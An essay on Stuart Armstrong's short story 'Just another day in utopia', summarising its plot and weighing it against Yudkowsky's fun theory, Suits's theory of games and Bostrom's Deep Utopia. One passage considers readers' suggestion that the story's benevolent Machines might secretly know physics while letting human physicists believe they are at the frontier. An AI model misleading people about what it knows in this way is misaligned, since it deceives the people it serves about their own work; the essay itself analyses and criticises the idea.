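# "Just another day in utopia": Stuart Armstrong's short story about daily life under friendly superintelligence

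## The story, its author and the ideas behind it

"Just another day in utopia" is a short science-fiction story by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. He posted it in December 2011 on LessWrong, a community site about rationality and the future of artificial intelligence. The story follows a woman called Ishtar through part of a day in a future without poverty, disease or unwanted death. Superintelligent AIs, which the characters call the Machines, protect people to the degree each has requested. Ishtar has asked for much less protection than most. She is an Adventurer, which means the Machines arrange danger for her at her request.

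The story is comic and paced like an adventure serial, but Armstrong had a serious problem in mind. Readers have seldom wanted to live in the many perfect societies that writers have described.

### What happens in the story

Ishtar falls asleep in the arms of her lover Ted and wakes up inside a safe in the cargo hold of a triplane, which is spiralling down towards a rebuilt temple of Solomon. She is mildly exasperated at first, since this sort of thing happens to her most weeks. Then she feels the adrenaline and starts to enjoy herself.

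She has to solve a puzzle to get out. She thumps the door, hears the tumblers shift and concludes that the lock responds to sound. She strikes sparks from a pebble hidden in her shoe and sees gilded French Baroque ornament in their light. She dates it to the reign of Louis XIV, which suggests the composer Jean-Baptiste Lully. The ornament looks snake-like, so she settles on *Persée*, Lully's opera about the death of Medusa, and hums it until the door gives way. With seconds left, she grabs a photograph and an axe, chops off one of the plane's wings and jumps out after it. Lasers on the temple shred the plane behind her while she ties herself to the wing to slow her fall. The Machines will not let the landing kill her, but it could still hurt, set back her search for Ted and, worst of all in her view, embarrass her socially.

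The photograph shows Ted in chains and smiling. A note underneath from Nero the 2nd, Ishtar's regular enemy, demands "the missing Stradivarius" by noon the next day. Nero cannot injure Ted, who has never agreed to more than brief, mild discomfort, but if Nero "kills" him within the adventure, Ted will feel honour-bound never to see Ishtar again. The violin is her last Stradivarius, and she has been trying to work out how Stradivari made his instruments. Nero might destroy it, and the loss would be permanent because Ishtar asked for adventures with real consequences. She is still weighing culture against love when she crashes into an oak tree shaped like a duck.

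She comes round fifteen minutes later to find a shotgun pointed at her face. The gun's owner, a handsome painter whose name she never learns, wants her off his land. She says "pause", which suspends an adventure for a while, and he puts down the gun and goes back to painting her lying unconscious in the tree. He has spent two hundred years shaping the hillside around them, trimming and tying ordinary oaks into animals and laying out gardens in the styles of ancient Persia, Japan, the Inca empire and others. He plans to paint the landscape when it is perfect. He has refused the Machines' protection for any of it, which astonishes Ishtar, and he has already lost it all twice.

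Moved by this, she hands him a battered papyrus scroll, her grandfather's diary with her own notes in it, and asks him to keep it for the children she hopes to have. Her grandfather brought her up, then decided that his grandchildren ought to lose their eldest generation, as people did in ancient times. Instead of dying, he had his intelligence boosted repeatedly and left human company to talk philosophy with the Machines. Ishtar thinks the Machines won't ignore the opportunity presented by a family diary in an unprotected garden, and will steer her children there one day. The painter remarks that their own meeting seems rather planned, and she agrees that it was. They make love in the garden. Then she says "unpause", he orders her off his property again, kisses her, and she runs out into the street under fire.

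Robot gangsters with Tommy guns chase Ishtar, and robot samurai block her way. They are robots because plenty of people want to play the evil mastermind but hardly anybody wants to be a henchman. Passers-by who have signed up for a slightly exciting week dive to the ground as the bullets narrowly miss them. During the chase, Ishtar calls her friend Sigsimund and arranges to meet her at the Temple of Tea. On the way she pauses the adventure again to vote on bringing extinct species back to the new Amazonian rainforests and to read up on the Stradivari.

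From here the story is mostly conversation. Sigsimund has spent 107 years helping people through heartbreak, jealousy and other emotional turmoil, which remain in a world without poverty or disease. She took an interest in Ishtar after Ishtar's long relationship with a physicist called Albert broke down over his need for monogamy. She has been recommending casual sex, so she is delighted to hear about the painter. She then suggests that Ishtar spend some time as a man, which Ishtar flatly rejects. Each accuses the other of belonging to a "tiny and dweebish minority". Ishtar points out that 99.7% of people have had adventures and Sigsimund has not. Sigsimund replies that only 32% make adventures a major part of their lives, and that far fewer live for them as Ishtar does.

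The temple's priest interrupts with a cup of tea he designed by running thousands of simulations of Ishtar's taste buds and brain stem. The experience lasts three seconds, and all she can say is "Wow!" By custom she owes him a gift in return, so she shares her private memory of a batch of cookies she baked during two decades as a housewife.

Sigsimund then mentions that Nero is a friend of hers too. He is happy, well balanced and looking for an easy relationship, and she hints that he and Ishtar might suit each other. Ishtar has been puzzling over the photograph, because Ted's chains looked too light, as though he were somewhere with weaker gravity than Earth's. She casually proposes a skiing trip to the mountains of Mars. Before they can leave, an enormous mechanical tiger paddles up the stream that runs through the temple, playing a tinny version of Nero's laughter. Ishtar arranges to meet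 Sigsimund the next day at the foot of Olympus Mons, if she survives the tiger, and leaps at it with a cheese knife. The story ends there, and Armstrong does not say whether she frees Ted or what becomes of the violin.

### Authorship and publication

LessWrong's *Fiction* page lists the story under Armstrong's username, Stuart_Armstrong, with the date 25 December 2011. A copy of that list saved in April 2025 showed 118 comments and a score of 147 points from readers' votes.

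The Christmas date matches Armstrong's own account. In a short note above the story, he wrote that he had been thinking about fun theory, a line of inquiry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and about how hard it is to invent utopias that people would like to live in. He had therefore written "a light utopia" for his friends to read at Christmas, and then decided to share it with the site's readers too. LessWrong then had two sections, Main for more finished work and Discussion for everything else. Armstrong first posted the story in Discussion, then reposted it in Main after readers told him it belonged there. (The index gives only one date and does not distinguish between the two postings.) One admirer wanted him to submit it to a professional science-fiction magazine that accepts reprints.

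Armstrong later acknowledged the story as his on two occasions. When he introduced "The Adventure", a longer utopian story, he called this one his previous attempt. The writer Calum Chace also published an excerpt on his website as a guest post by Armstrong, with links to the full text and to "The Adventure". Chace introduced him as a fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute who worked on how to turn humanity's "partially defined values" into goals for an AI. Chace said Armstrong was probably best known for work with the AI company DeepMind on stopping an AI from resisting being switched off.

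Armstrong wrote the story, and the theory behind it is Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky also wrote a separate utopian story, "Failed Utopia #4-2" (January 2009), as part of his work on fun theory.

Chace's version ends just before the Temple of Tea, so it leaves out the priest and the tiger, and Sigsimund appears only on a virtual screen when Ishtar calls her during the chase. The wording also differs in places. In the LessWrong text, Ishtar's fainting fit is a sign that the Machines are "only granting her partial success" in her escape, whereas in the excerpt they have judged the escape to be only a partial success. The excerpt's wording implies that the Machines scored a result Ishtar had earned, rather than deciding it for her. This small change affects how much of her life is her own doing.

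The story struck Chace as an "admirable blend" of Iain M. Banks and Roger Williams's 1994 novella *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. He did not explain the comparison. In Banks's Culture novels, superintelligent Minds run a spacefaring society whose people live in plenty. In Williams's novella, an all-powerful computer will not let anybody die, and the heroine fills her endless life with staged, violent deaths. Ishtar has the comforts of Banks's society and some of the appetite for danger of Williams's heroine, but unlike that heroine she is enjoying herself. At least one LessWrong commenter was also reminded of *Prime Intellect*, and meant it as praise.

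Some readers have since remembered the story without its title or its author's name. In a comment on Tomás B.'s *The Maker of MIND* (2021), another LessWrong story about a world under the care of an AI, a reader described a woman who jumps out of a plane and lands in an unprotected garden, and asked what the story was called. In the blogger Ozy's *Interview with Alicorn on how story conflict is optional*, the fiction writer Alicorn identified it by its endangered Stradivarius and could find only a copy that somebody had put on LinkedIn. Ozy later added a note that the original had been found on LessWrong. People who collect such stories do know it by name. The LessWrong post *my favorite depiction of utopia* lists it among utopian or nearly utopian worlds, along with "The Adventure", the Culture and "Failed Utopia #4-2".

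### Friendly AI, fun theory and eutopia

Armstrong told his readers that, considering his audience, the story lay only "a short inferential distance from normality". Inferential distance is LessWrong's phrase for the number of unfamiliar steps between what a reader accepts and what a writer wants to convey. The distance is longer for other readers, because Armstrong took several of Yudkowsky's ideas for granted.

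The oldest of them is Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a very powerful AI whose goals are good for humans. Yudkowsky holds that an AI far more capable than people would reshape the world to suit its goals, and that a goal picked at random would almost certainly leave nothing that people care about. Someone therefore has to choose the goals with great care before the AI becomes powerful. Armstrong never uses the term in the story, but the Machines are what a successful attempt to build Friendly AI would produce, and the plot starts long after that success.

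Even if an AI is friendly and can provide almost anything, it is not obvious what it ought to provide. Yudkowsky took up that question in a series of essays between December 2008 and January 2009, under the name fun theory. LessWrong's reference page *Fun Theory* defines it as the study of "how to design for fun in future society". "Fun" here means everything that makes a life worth living, which for Yudkowsky covers many things, including challenge, learning, love, beauty, company and pleasure. A designer who maximises only one of these loses the rest. The standard example is the "wirehead", a person who gets endless bliss from direct stimulation of the brain and never does anything again.

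Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for asking. George Orwell had complained that the Christian Heaven, as usually portrayed, would attract nobody, and Yudkowsky thought that descriptions of a good technological future had the same problem. Critics of life extension, for instance, argue that people who lived for centuries would be bored. If nobody can describe a future worth wanting, people may lose the will to work towards one. A story that makes such a future look enjoyable is a partial answer to the critics, though it shows only that a writer can make one day entertaining.

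Yudkowsky used the word eutopia, from the Greek for "good place", for the kind of place he was after. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), he contrasted it with the ordinary literary utopia, which he called "reassuring, unsurprising, and dull". He imagined Benjamin Franklin brought to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but much of what he saw would still amaze, disgust and frighten him. Yudkowsky expected a good future to have the same effect on people alive today, precisely because it would be better than the present. Armstrong, however, had set out to write something light for his friends, and most of what might startle a visitor to Ishtar's world comes across as a joke.

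The last idea, coherent extrapolated volition, was raised by one of the first commenters, who praised Armstrong for building a "toy model" of a world based on it. It is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a Friendly AI's goals should be. Yudkowsky started from the fact that people often ask for things they would not want if they understood them. His AI would first work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better (the extrapolation), then act where those wishes agree (the coherence).

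The commenter's label fits some of the story. Ishtar did not ask to meet the painter, and the Machines evidently foresaw that she would be glad to. But most of the protection and danger in her world comes from choices people have made openly, and people vote on what to do about the extinct species. Armstrong also doesn't explain how the Machines got their goals, which is what the proposal is about. People who knew more and thought better might well want to keep choosing for themselves, in which case an AI built to Yudkowsky's plan could produce a world like Ishtar's. So could an AI that simply did what people asked, within limits.

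## What the Machines do and what they leave to people

The Machines could arrange every detail of Ishtar's life, and much of the story's interest comes from where they stop. Often they stop because a person has told them to, and in physics they stop because of an agreement that covers everyone. The tea at the temple comes with a safeguard against the pleasure it gives. Elsewhere the Machines do a great deal, usually without announcing it.

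### Choosing how much help to accept

Ishtar has chosen a high level of excitement, but not the maximum, which she thinks is for "complete masochists". She allows herself to feel moderate pain, and she can decide whether the crash into the oak leaves her with a dramatic scar. People set the safety level of their property separately, and if an owner sets it to total, the Machines will not let anybody else's adventure damage it. Places seem to have levels too, since adventures intrude on the Temple of Tea just often enough to give its guests a slight thrill.

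People also turn down help that has nothing to do with danger. They could get rid of jealousy and heartbreak artificially, but most refuse because they fear becoming less than human. They would rather take their troubles to someone like Sigsimund.

Using the pause is also a choice, and it can bring an advantage. What Ishtar reads about the Stradivari during a pause may well help her with the problem Nero has set. In the LessWrong text, most Adventurers disdain the pause because they think it ruins the purity of the experience, which makes Ishtar rather soft by their standards. In Armstrong's later excerpt on Chace's site, only some Adventurers disdain it, so Ishtar is ordinary in using it.

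### Leaving physics to humans

Ishtar's former partner Albert has work to do because humans and the Machines have agreed that only humans will do physics research. Humans therefore make every fundamental discovery in the field unaided. Physics is one of several such areas, but Armstrong does not name the others. He also does not explain who negotiated for humanity, or whether people could vote to end the arrangement.

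Individual settings would not work here, because one impatient person could ask the Machines for a law of nature and end everyone's search for it. Once the Machines had published the law, people who dislike spoilers could avoid reading it, but they could no longer be the first to discover it.

*Deep Utopia*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), considers a future in which superintelligence has gone well and nobody's effort serves any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander's account of the book, notes that people there can admire scientific truths but won't be asked to help find more. Bostrom has since suggested that people with very long lives might prefer to spread the mysteries out. "Ignorance might become a scarce commodity," he says in Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), and people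 might keep some on the shelf like a rare champagne. Bostrom was talking about a personal choice, whereas Armstrong's agreement rations ignorance for the whole species, including people who would rather know.

LessWrong readers disagreed about whether the agreement was wise. One welcomed it as a personal requirement for a utopia, since "spoilers are so boring". Another replied that physics was too important to leave to humans, and possibly too difficult as well. This reader gave no reason, but one possible reason is that the Machines look after everybody's safety, which a law of physics unknown to them could threaten. A further reply suggested that an AI could work out the physics and not tell the physicists, much as a parent might let a child take a toaster apart instead of explaining how it works.

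The comparison works only if the physicists know what is going on. A child with a toaster knows that grown-ups understand toasters. If the Machines say openly that they have the answers and will keep them to themselves, they deceive nobody, though Albert loses the chance to be the first to know anything. If they let him believe that he is at the frontier, they mislead him about his life's work. They would also be breaking the agreement as Armstrong describes it, which reserves the research itself for humans. Silence would be hard to keep up too, because the Machines could hardly let a physicist run an experiment that they knew would kill people, and stepping in would give away part of the answer.

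### Pleasure without craving

The priest's tea is a "super-stimulus", a pleasure far stronger than anything natural. As the pleasure fades, Ishtar recognises the signs that something has inhibited her dopamine system, which makes people want things. She considers this an essential precaution against addiction. She likes the tea more than anything else in recent memory but feels no irresistible desire for more.

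One reader called this a "nice touch". Another in the same discussion recalled the reverse, a weapon in a strategy game that makes people miserable by giving them an insatiable desire for products that do not exist.

Ishtar does not seem to have asked for the precaution, and Armstrong does not say whether she could have declined it. It overrides her in a small way but protects her other choices. If she craved the tea, she would keep asking for it, and a world built around people's requests would have to keep supplying it. That would bring her close to the wirehead of fun theory. Instead she has three seconds of joy and goes back to gossiping about Nero.

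The safeguard removes only the craving. Someone could still decide calmly that nothing else was as good as the tea, and spend a century in the temple. Ishtar's own taste for other things keeps her from doing so.

### Protection and planning

The Machines seem to keep people alive whatever level of excitement they choose. In the gunfight, the bullets miss the passers-by narrowly and, as Armstrong puts it, "carefully". A few people choose to die, but so rarely that each death is widely publicised. The Machines have also worked Ishtar's grandfather's diary into her adventures, and they plan meetings that seem to happen by chance.

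One reader stressed how impressive this is if Ishtar's world is physical, "an actual collection of quarks", as it presumably is. Whoever runs a simulation could delete a stray bullet, but in a physical street the Machines have to get the guns, the gangsters and the pedestrians into the right places beforehand. The reader guessed that the Machines are extraordinarily good at making plans that succeed however events turn out, and that they do not have microscopic machines everywhere and cannot predict chaotic systems in general.

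Another reader could not tell whether Ishtar was a brain in a vat, and nothing in the story rules it out. A physical world fits better with things that can be lost for good, since it has no saved copy to restore. It also makes the Machines' planning more intrusive, because to bring Ishtar down in one particular oak, they would have had to foresee or control the path of the plane, the temple's lasers and the moment she jumped.

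### The painter's garden

The painter wants no adventures in his garden. He has set its safety level to zero, which "just wasn't done", and he has to guard it with a shotgun because the Machines will not keep adventures out.

Yet he depends on their world in ways he does not seem to take into account. He has spent two centuries trimming oaks, far longer than a natural lifespan. His garden's safety level is zero, but Armstrong never mentions what level the man has set for his own body. When Ishtar says "pause", it holds off her pursuers and he can put the gun down, so an arrangement of the Machines protects his trees for a while. The Machines almost certainly sent Ishtar too, as both she and the painter recognise.

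Readers enjoyed the inconsistency. One comment compared him to nature lovers who talk about nature on their mobile phones, since he too doesn't count some artifices as artificial. Another pointed out that the Machines had just dropped a love interest on him. Somebody described an aunt who dyed her hair but disapproved of breast implants because a woman should accept her own body. In his defence, a reader suggested that by "normal" he might mean what most people mean, the way things were when he was young, which for him includes living for several centuries.

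That defence clears him of hypocrisy, because he can draw the line where he likes and he did trim and tie the trees himself. But he cannot stop the Machines from using him. Ishtar's fall wrecked part of an oak he had shaped by hand, and if the Machines planned the meeting, they presumably planned the landing too. He may think the visit was worth the damage, but nobody asked him beforehand. Zero safety means the Machines will not protect the garden from Adventurers, and it seems also to mean that they may steer one into it.

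### Is chosen difficulty real?

Ishtar and the painter have both made life harder than it needs to be, and both take the hardship seriously. They could argue that a difficulty someone has chosen is as real as one that nature imposed. A task is difficult if it takes skill or effort and the person attempting it may fail. People can make a task more difficult by giving up the easy ways of doing it, and they then need the same skill and effort as if they had never had those ways. Ishtar's safe opens to the right opera, and she would have to know Lully just as well if a real kidnapper had locked her in.

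The philosopher Bernard Suits built a theory of games on choices of this kind. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes both this and his fuller definition, in which a player tries to bring about some state of affairs, such as being across a finishing line, using only the means that the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, and the player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible. Suits called this acceptance the "lusory attitude".

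Ishtar's attempt to rescue Ted fits the definition. She wants him free and could presumably ask the Machines to free him, but she does not because then there would be no adventure. *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019) quotes Suits on people who enter a labyrinth for fun and want to get out of it "labyrinthically", much as Ishtar has to leave the safe operatically.

Suits also imagined a Utopia in which machines grant every wish as soon as someone thinks of it, so people have nothing left to do but play. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) explains that much of today's work would survive there as "games by default". Anyone who built a house or did scientific research would be choosing a less efficient method, because the machines could do it for them. Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia* gives carpentry as Suits's own example. On this account, the painter's gardening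 and Albert's physics are both games.

The painter would probably object, and he would have a point. One of the reviews collected on the blog page *Bernard Suits* (2022) discusses whether knitting a sweater is a game. Buying one may be quicker, but a knitter may want a hand-knitted sweater, which a machine cannot make. Similarly, the painter is playing a game if he wants a perfect landscape, because the Machines offer a faster route to one. But if he wants a landscape he made with his own hands, there is no faster route, and the goal itself requires the two hundred years.

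A sceptic can reply that a danger is just a game if someone can pause it or a guardian will stop it short of death. Suits would agree that Ishtar is playing a game, but he gives no reason to think this makes her task easier. In one of his examples, Smith reaches the start of a 200-metre race just after learning that there is a bomb in the grandstand across the track. Man-eating tigers roam the infield, so his quickest way to the bomb is round the track with the other runners. Only the others are playing a game, because they keep to the track for the sake of the race while he does so to avoid the tigers, but the running is equally hard for all of them.

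A stronger sceptical objection concerns what Ishtar stands to lose. In Suits's Utopia, as Philosophical Disquisitions describes it, games can be fun but nothing of value depends on winning them. Armstrong's characters can ask for real stakes, meaning losses that the Machines will not undo. The painter has twice lost his garden, and Ishtar may lose Ted or the violin. These stakes answer the complaint, but she is still not risking her life. She believes that only "real danger and challenge" can thrill her as her adventures do. The challenge, pain and possible losses are real, but the mortal danger is mostly staged.

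Bostrom briefly mentions a stricter arrangement, in which some zones have no machines to come to the rescue and a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, liked this idea best of anything in it. He asks what should happen if the dying climber shouts that he regrets his choice, and whether such zones need a safe word. Ishtar can say "pause", which is something like a safe word. It makes her adventures less dangerous, but it also helps to make them her own choice. Suits held that games must be voluntary, and Yorke saw a difficulty for people born into a life of nothing but games. He found the answer in a passage where Suits allows them to will themselves free of the machines. Ishtar woke up in a safe that she had not agreed to enter that night, and if she could not stop the adventure, it would be hard to tell it from an abduction.

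Some people would still want their efforts to matter to somebody. Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, describes "artificial purpose", Bostrom's term for absorbing challenges that an AI designs for people whose work nobody needs. Hammerton expects this to satisfy some people and leave others asking what the point is. Bostrom also suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless a second person climbs Everest, which would give the climber somebody to save from sadness. Alexander found this "a little gimmicky". Ted's vow never to see Ishtar again if Nero "kills" him works in much the same way, and Ted is smiling in the photograph. The diary Ishtar leaves for her children is a better example of effort that matters to somebody. The Independent reports that Bostrom also finds purpose in acts such as making a gift by hand for someone the maker cares about, and no Machine could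 give the diary in Ishtar's place.

The argument for chosen difficulty also holds only if Ishtar's success depends on what she does. The word "judged" in the excerpt fits this. If the Machines were "granting" her a partial success, as in the LessWrong text, she might have fainted in that oak however well she hummed. Even in that text, she concludes that she must try harder next time, which makes sense only if trying harder would help. But the Machines evidently wanted her to meet the painter, and a perfect escape might have landed her somewhere else.

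## Does the story meet the requirements of fun theory?

Yudkowsky condensed his essays on fun theory into *31 Laws of Fun* (January 2009), a list of advice for imagining a world where people might actually want to live. Armstrong's note above his story mentions fun theory but not the list. The list is still a fair test of the story, because Armstrong was trying to imagine such a world.

The laws of fun theory are also a demanding test, and Yudkowsky left "the simultaneous solution of all these design requirements" as an exercise for the reader. Some of the laws need more room than a short story has. For example, any individual's life should keep getting better, and nobody can tell from a single day whether Ishtar's does.

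### An ordinary day, with pain in it

The first law is to imagine a typical day in the life of someone who has had time to adapt. Yudkowsky uses Heaven as an example of getting this wrong. Streets of gold and no more work would sound wonderful to an exhausted peasant, but two months later the peasant might be bored. Armstrong follows the advice, starting with his title. Ishtar reacts to waking up in a safe with "Again!", and the story has no visitor from the past who is shown around.

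The third law concerns work. Yudkowsky thinks that making a life easier, like making a video game easier, doesn't always improve it. He recommends replacing drudgery with better challenges, not eliminating effort. Ishtar's escape from the triplane is one such challenge, while robots handle the henchmen's drudgery. Even as a housewife, she found a challenge in baking, and her best cookies took a great deal of chemistry research.

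Pain is harder to justify than effort. Law 24 starts from the imbalance that an unskilled torturer can cause more intense pain in thirty seconds than the most skilled lover can cause pleasure in thirty minutes. A better world could correct this by limiting pain or abolishing it. If pain were limited, a careless person might still get a blister from a hot stove, but a moment's inattention would never put anyone in a wheelchair for life. Armstrong's world comes close to both options, because Ishtar has chosen to feel some pain and Ted hardly any.

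Yudkowsky ruled out the painless world only for fiction, because of how stories work, and left open which would be better in reality. *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story*, a post by a professional storyteller on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his observation that books on writing all insist on conflict. So Ishtar's bruises may be there more for the reader's benefit than for hers. Ted, smiling in his chains, gives no sign that his life lacks anything, but it would give a writer little to tell. Several other laws also mix advice on living with advice on writing, and an author can satisfy them by telling a good story about a place that would be less good to live in.

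### Consequences, lovers and enemies

Yudkowsky's twelfth law is that life should not consist of disconnected episodes without long-term consequences. Playing one great video game after another doesn't add up to a life story. Ishtar's weekly adventures could have that fault, but some things carry over from one to the next, such as her enmity with Nero, her grandfather's diary and a violin she could lose for good.

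One reader of *31 Laws of Fun* thought Yudkowsky had underestimated games. People can learn from them, talk about them afterwards, and compete or cooperate in them, so even a virtual experience can have consequences. Ishtar's fall from the plane supports this view, because on the way down she dreads embarrassment most, and embarrassment requires only that other people watch and remember.

Law 21 is about other people, who are among the most complicated things anyone has to deal with. Sympathy also makes dealing with them very different from operating a machine. Yudkowsky therefore thinks a world where people need each other less is a step in the wrong direction, and he warns authors against giving characters artificially perfect lovers. Most of the people Ishtar cares about are real and can be inconvenient for her. Albert needed monogamy, Ted has scruples that could end the relationship,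 and Sigsimund gives advice she doesn't want.

The painter is a harder case. The Machines apparently picked him out for her, though they did not make him to order. Law 22 leaves some room for this. Yudkowsky accepts that men's and women's desires fit together badly, and he would rather nudge people towards a better fit than solve the problem by magic. An introduction is gentler than such a nudge because it changes neither person.

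Yudkowsky also expects a good world to run short of victims to rescue. In law 31 he forbids writers to fill the gap with a Dark Lord who is about to kill everybody, and tells them to find something "slightly less awful" for their characters to care about. Nero decorates his capital letters with tiny heads on spikes, as a Dark Lord might, but he threatens only a violin and a love affair. He fits Yudkowsky's final advice that life never becomes boringly easy as long as characters can make things difficult for each other.

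This may be less difficult than it sounds. Under Armstrong's later post *The Challenge of Writing Utopia*, a reader argued that most sitcoms and soap operas already take place in something like utopia, because nobody in them is at risk of dying and the plots are about small shifts in social standing. The conversation in the Temple of Tea would suit a sitcom. Sigsimund arrives with a new face that has a rainbow grin and eyebrows the size of maple leaves. She says it brings out the best in her friends because nobody likes it and nobody dares say so.

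### Gods in the background

Law 14 is that human minds should not have to compete on equal terms with vastly superior ones. Most people dislike being overshadowed, and a human hero is no longer the main character once there is a god in the plot. Yudkowsky's examples are C. S. Lewis's Narnia and Banks's Culture. An author could change the characters' emotions so that they don't mind being unnecessary, but human readers would still mind, so in fiction the gods have to stay well away.

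Ishtar's grandfather, who has boosted intelligence, stays away instead of solving her puzzles for her. The Machines have no lines and leave physics to humans, and Ishtar's opponent is another person.

But the Machines also choose the setting and some of the participants, and may even decide the outcome. Ishtar remains the main character because they want her to be. Yudkowsky thought that in reality powerful AIs could probably be "neither sentient nor meddlesome". Armstrong's Machines are certainly meddlesome, and a man with a hugely enlarged mind finds them worth talking philosophy with, which raises the question of whether they are sentient.

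Their meddling conflicts with law 13, which says that people should make their own destinies, and that nobody should choreograph their lives so thoroughly that they no longer need to plan them. Yudkowsky's simple solution is a world with stable rules that are the same for everyone. If whoever sets it up chooses the rules well, no power needs to optimise individual lives afterwards.

*Free to Optimize*, the essay behind this law, opens with *stare decisis*, the legal principle that courts follow precedent. Following precedent makes the law predictable, so people can plan around how a court will rule even if the ruling isn't the wisest one possible. Yudkowsky had previously taken the principle for mere respect for the past, as foolish as binding engineers to the decisions of earlier engineers. He thought that a good way to help people, though perhaps not the best, might be to give them a world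 whose rules are similarly predictable, "stable and understandable enough that people can manipulate them".

Safety levels and the pause are rules of that kind, but the diary and the painter come from plans that the Machines made for Ishtar alone.

The natural defence is that she consented. She asked for adventures, somebody has to plan them, and a person who pays to ride a ghost train does not become the operator's pawn. This defence works for the triplane and the safe. It is weaker for the painter, because as far as Armstrong tells us, she asked for danger but not for a lover, and the painter asked for nothing. Her consent also shows only that nobody has wronged her. Yudkowsky was worried that people would have too little left to decide, and people can consent to that.

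A better defence is that Ishtar understands the Machines and uses them. Their taste in plots has become one of the rules of her world, and she relies on it to plan a generation ahead when she leaves the diary with the painter. *Free to Optimize* reminded one reader of Dungeons & Dragons, and the comparison suits Ishtar. A game master invents dangers for the particular players at the table, but the rules apply to all of them, and experienced players learn to work with the game master's habits. Ishtar does the same with the Machines, so she is still planning her own future.

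This defence works for Ishtar but not for her future children, because she and the Machines have already decided which garden they will stumble into. It doesn't help the painter either. A commenter on another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Building Weirdtopia*, imagined an economy run by a Computer whose advice everyone is free to ignore. Ignoring it achieves nothing, because the Computer has predicted who will do so and allowed for it. The painter may be in much the same position, since his two centuries of stubborn independence made his garden worth sending Ishtar to.

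### The way out that is always open

Law 17 is that more options do not always help people. In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky defends this against the argument that an extra option can do no harm because a rational person can ignore any option worse than what they already have. He describes a computer game in which players can take a long, difficult route or a corridor beside it that bypasses all the enemies and provides the same items and experience. The corridor is always visible out of the corner of the player's eye. Players who never use it still know that they needn't be fighting, and they have to keep refusing it. Yudkowsky also imagines a Devil who ruins someone's life solely by offering options that the person never takes.

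Law 18 covers the extreme case, in which the temptations are huge and dangerous. Someone surrounded by very addictive drugs needs willpower that never fails. The safeguard in the priest's tea removes most of that danger.

Nothing similar removes the option to pause, which is available in every gunfight. Adventurers who scorn pausing have apparently reached Yudkowsky's conclusion by themselves, but on his account scorning the option is not enough, because they could still use it.

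Ishtar's consent to her adventures does not settle whether the story meets the requirements of fun theory. Yudkowsky warns against the assurance that "people can always just say no", which he thinks comforts outside readers more than it would the inhabitants. Consent is also part of the problem in Ishtar's case, because the option to pause keeps her adventures voluntary but weakens them.

The best reply is that the pause interrupts the challenge without getting her past it, as a corridor would. When she says "unpause", the gangsters are still there with their Tommy guns. That seems right, except that her reading on the Stradivari may give her some help.

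There is a wider corridor, however, because Ishtar could presumably ask for a quieter life and have the Machines bring Ted home. Embarrassment and Ted's sense of honour discourage her, rather like the "difficult locks" that Yudkowsky wants on dangerous options. Armstrong may also have given her a firmer lock without explaining it. The passers-by in the gunfight have all opted for slight excitement "that week", so perhaps people choose a level for a fixed period. If Ishtar cannot lower hers until the week ends, she cannot use the corridor while someone is shooting at her.

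The painter suggests instead that the visible corridor can add to the value of the long route. He talks about his unaided work with "dour satisfaction", and he could hardly take pride in refusing help that nobody had offered. Yudkowsky's game leaves out players like him, though there must be plenty of them.

People also differ in how much they want to do for themselves. Yudkowsky recommends in law 10 that people do interesting things with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understand how to build. Alicorn, in the discussion of the 2012 LessWrong post *Local Ordinances of Fun*, did not want to stop anybody from living like that, but found it unappealing and objected to enforcing it. Another reader, SarahC, was more sympathetic. She found helplessness demoralising, and thought the worst thing in life for her and many people she knew was the awareness of not being good at much.

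Armstrong's world suits both the painter, who trims every oak himself, and Sigsimund, who sends out a question and has the answer in her mind a second later. A designer who followed Yudkowsky more strictly would have to take something away from one of them.

### Does a good future have to be frightening?

*Eutopia is Scary* centres on the argument that the modern world would probably horrify Benjamin Franklin. Yudkowsky supports it with examples of how the past shocks people today because standards have changed. A film from 1950 may show a man slapping a woman, and people in the sixteenth century set cats on fire for entertainment. If standards keep improving, a good future will contain things that would shock people today, and an author whose world comforts everybody has probably left out some of the improvement.

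A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* asked how anybody knows that the world has improved, and suggested that Franklin might be horrified because some modern things are horrifying. Another replied that the things likely to upset him are either really bad, like nuclear bombs, or, like gay marriage, the result of dropping old taboos. This reader added that dropping such taboos is most of what people mean by moral progress. But a third pointed out that the people who held those taboos probably counted them among their deepest values.

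This is a serious difficulty, because the shock feels the same whether the future has improved or gone wrong. Yudkowsky accepts this. He thinks most possible changes are for the worse, and he calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non sequiturs. But he recommends shock as an exercise for writers. His own early proposals were safe and sober, with everything voluntary, "clearly lighted exit signs" and plenty of volume controls. Then he tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place. He added every arguably good idea that offended him, such as getting rid of science textbooks because they spoil the discoveries. He soon found this world so attractive that he began to wonder whether the ideas were right.

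In *Building Weirdtopia*, Yudkowsky turned this into an exercise for others. For each area of life, the writer describes a utopia and a dystopia, both of which confirm what the writer already believed. The writer then invents a "Weirdtopia", which doesn't confirm those beliefs but is at least arguably better than the utopia.

Most of Armstrong's world fits the category of plain utopia. People can adjust the level of excitement and use a pause to get out. Ishtar would feel at home in Yudkowsky's sample utopia for the mind, which includes AIs far more powerful than humans that don't hurt anyone who hasn't asked to be hurt, signed a consent form and clicked "Yes" three times. Only the rule about physics comes close to his weird entry for science, in which people keep discoveries secret to avoid spoiling the surprise.

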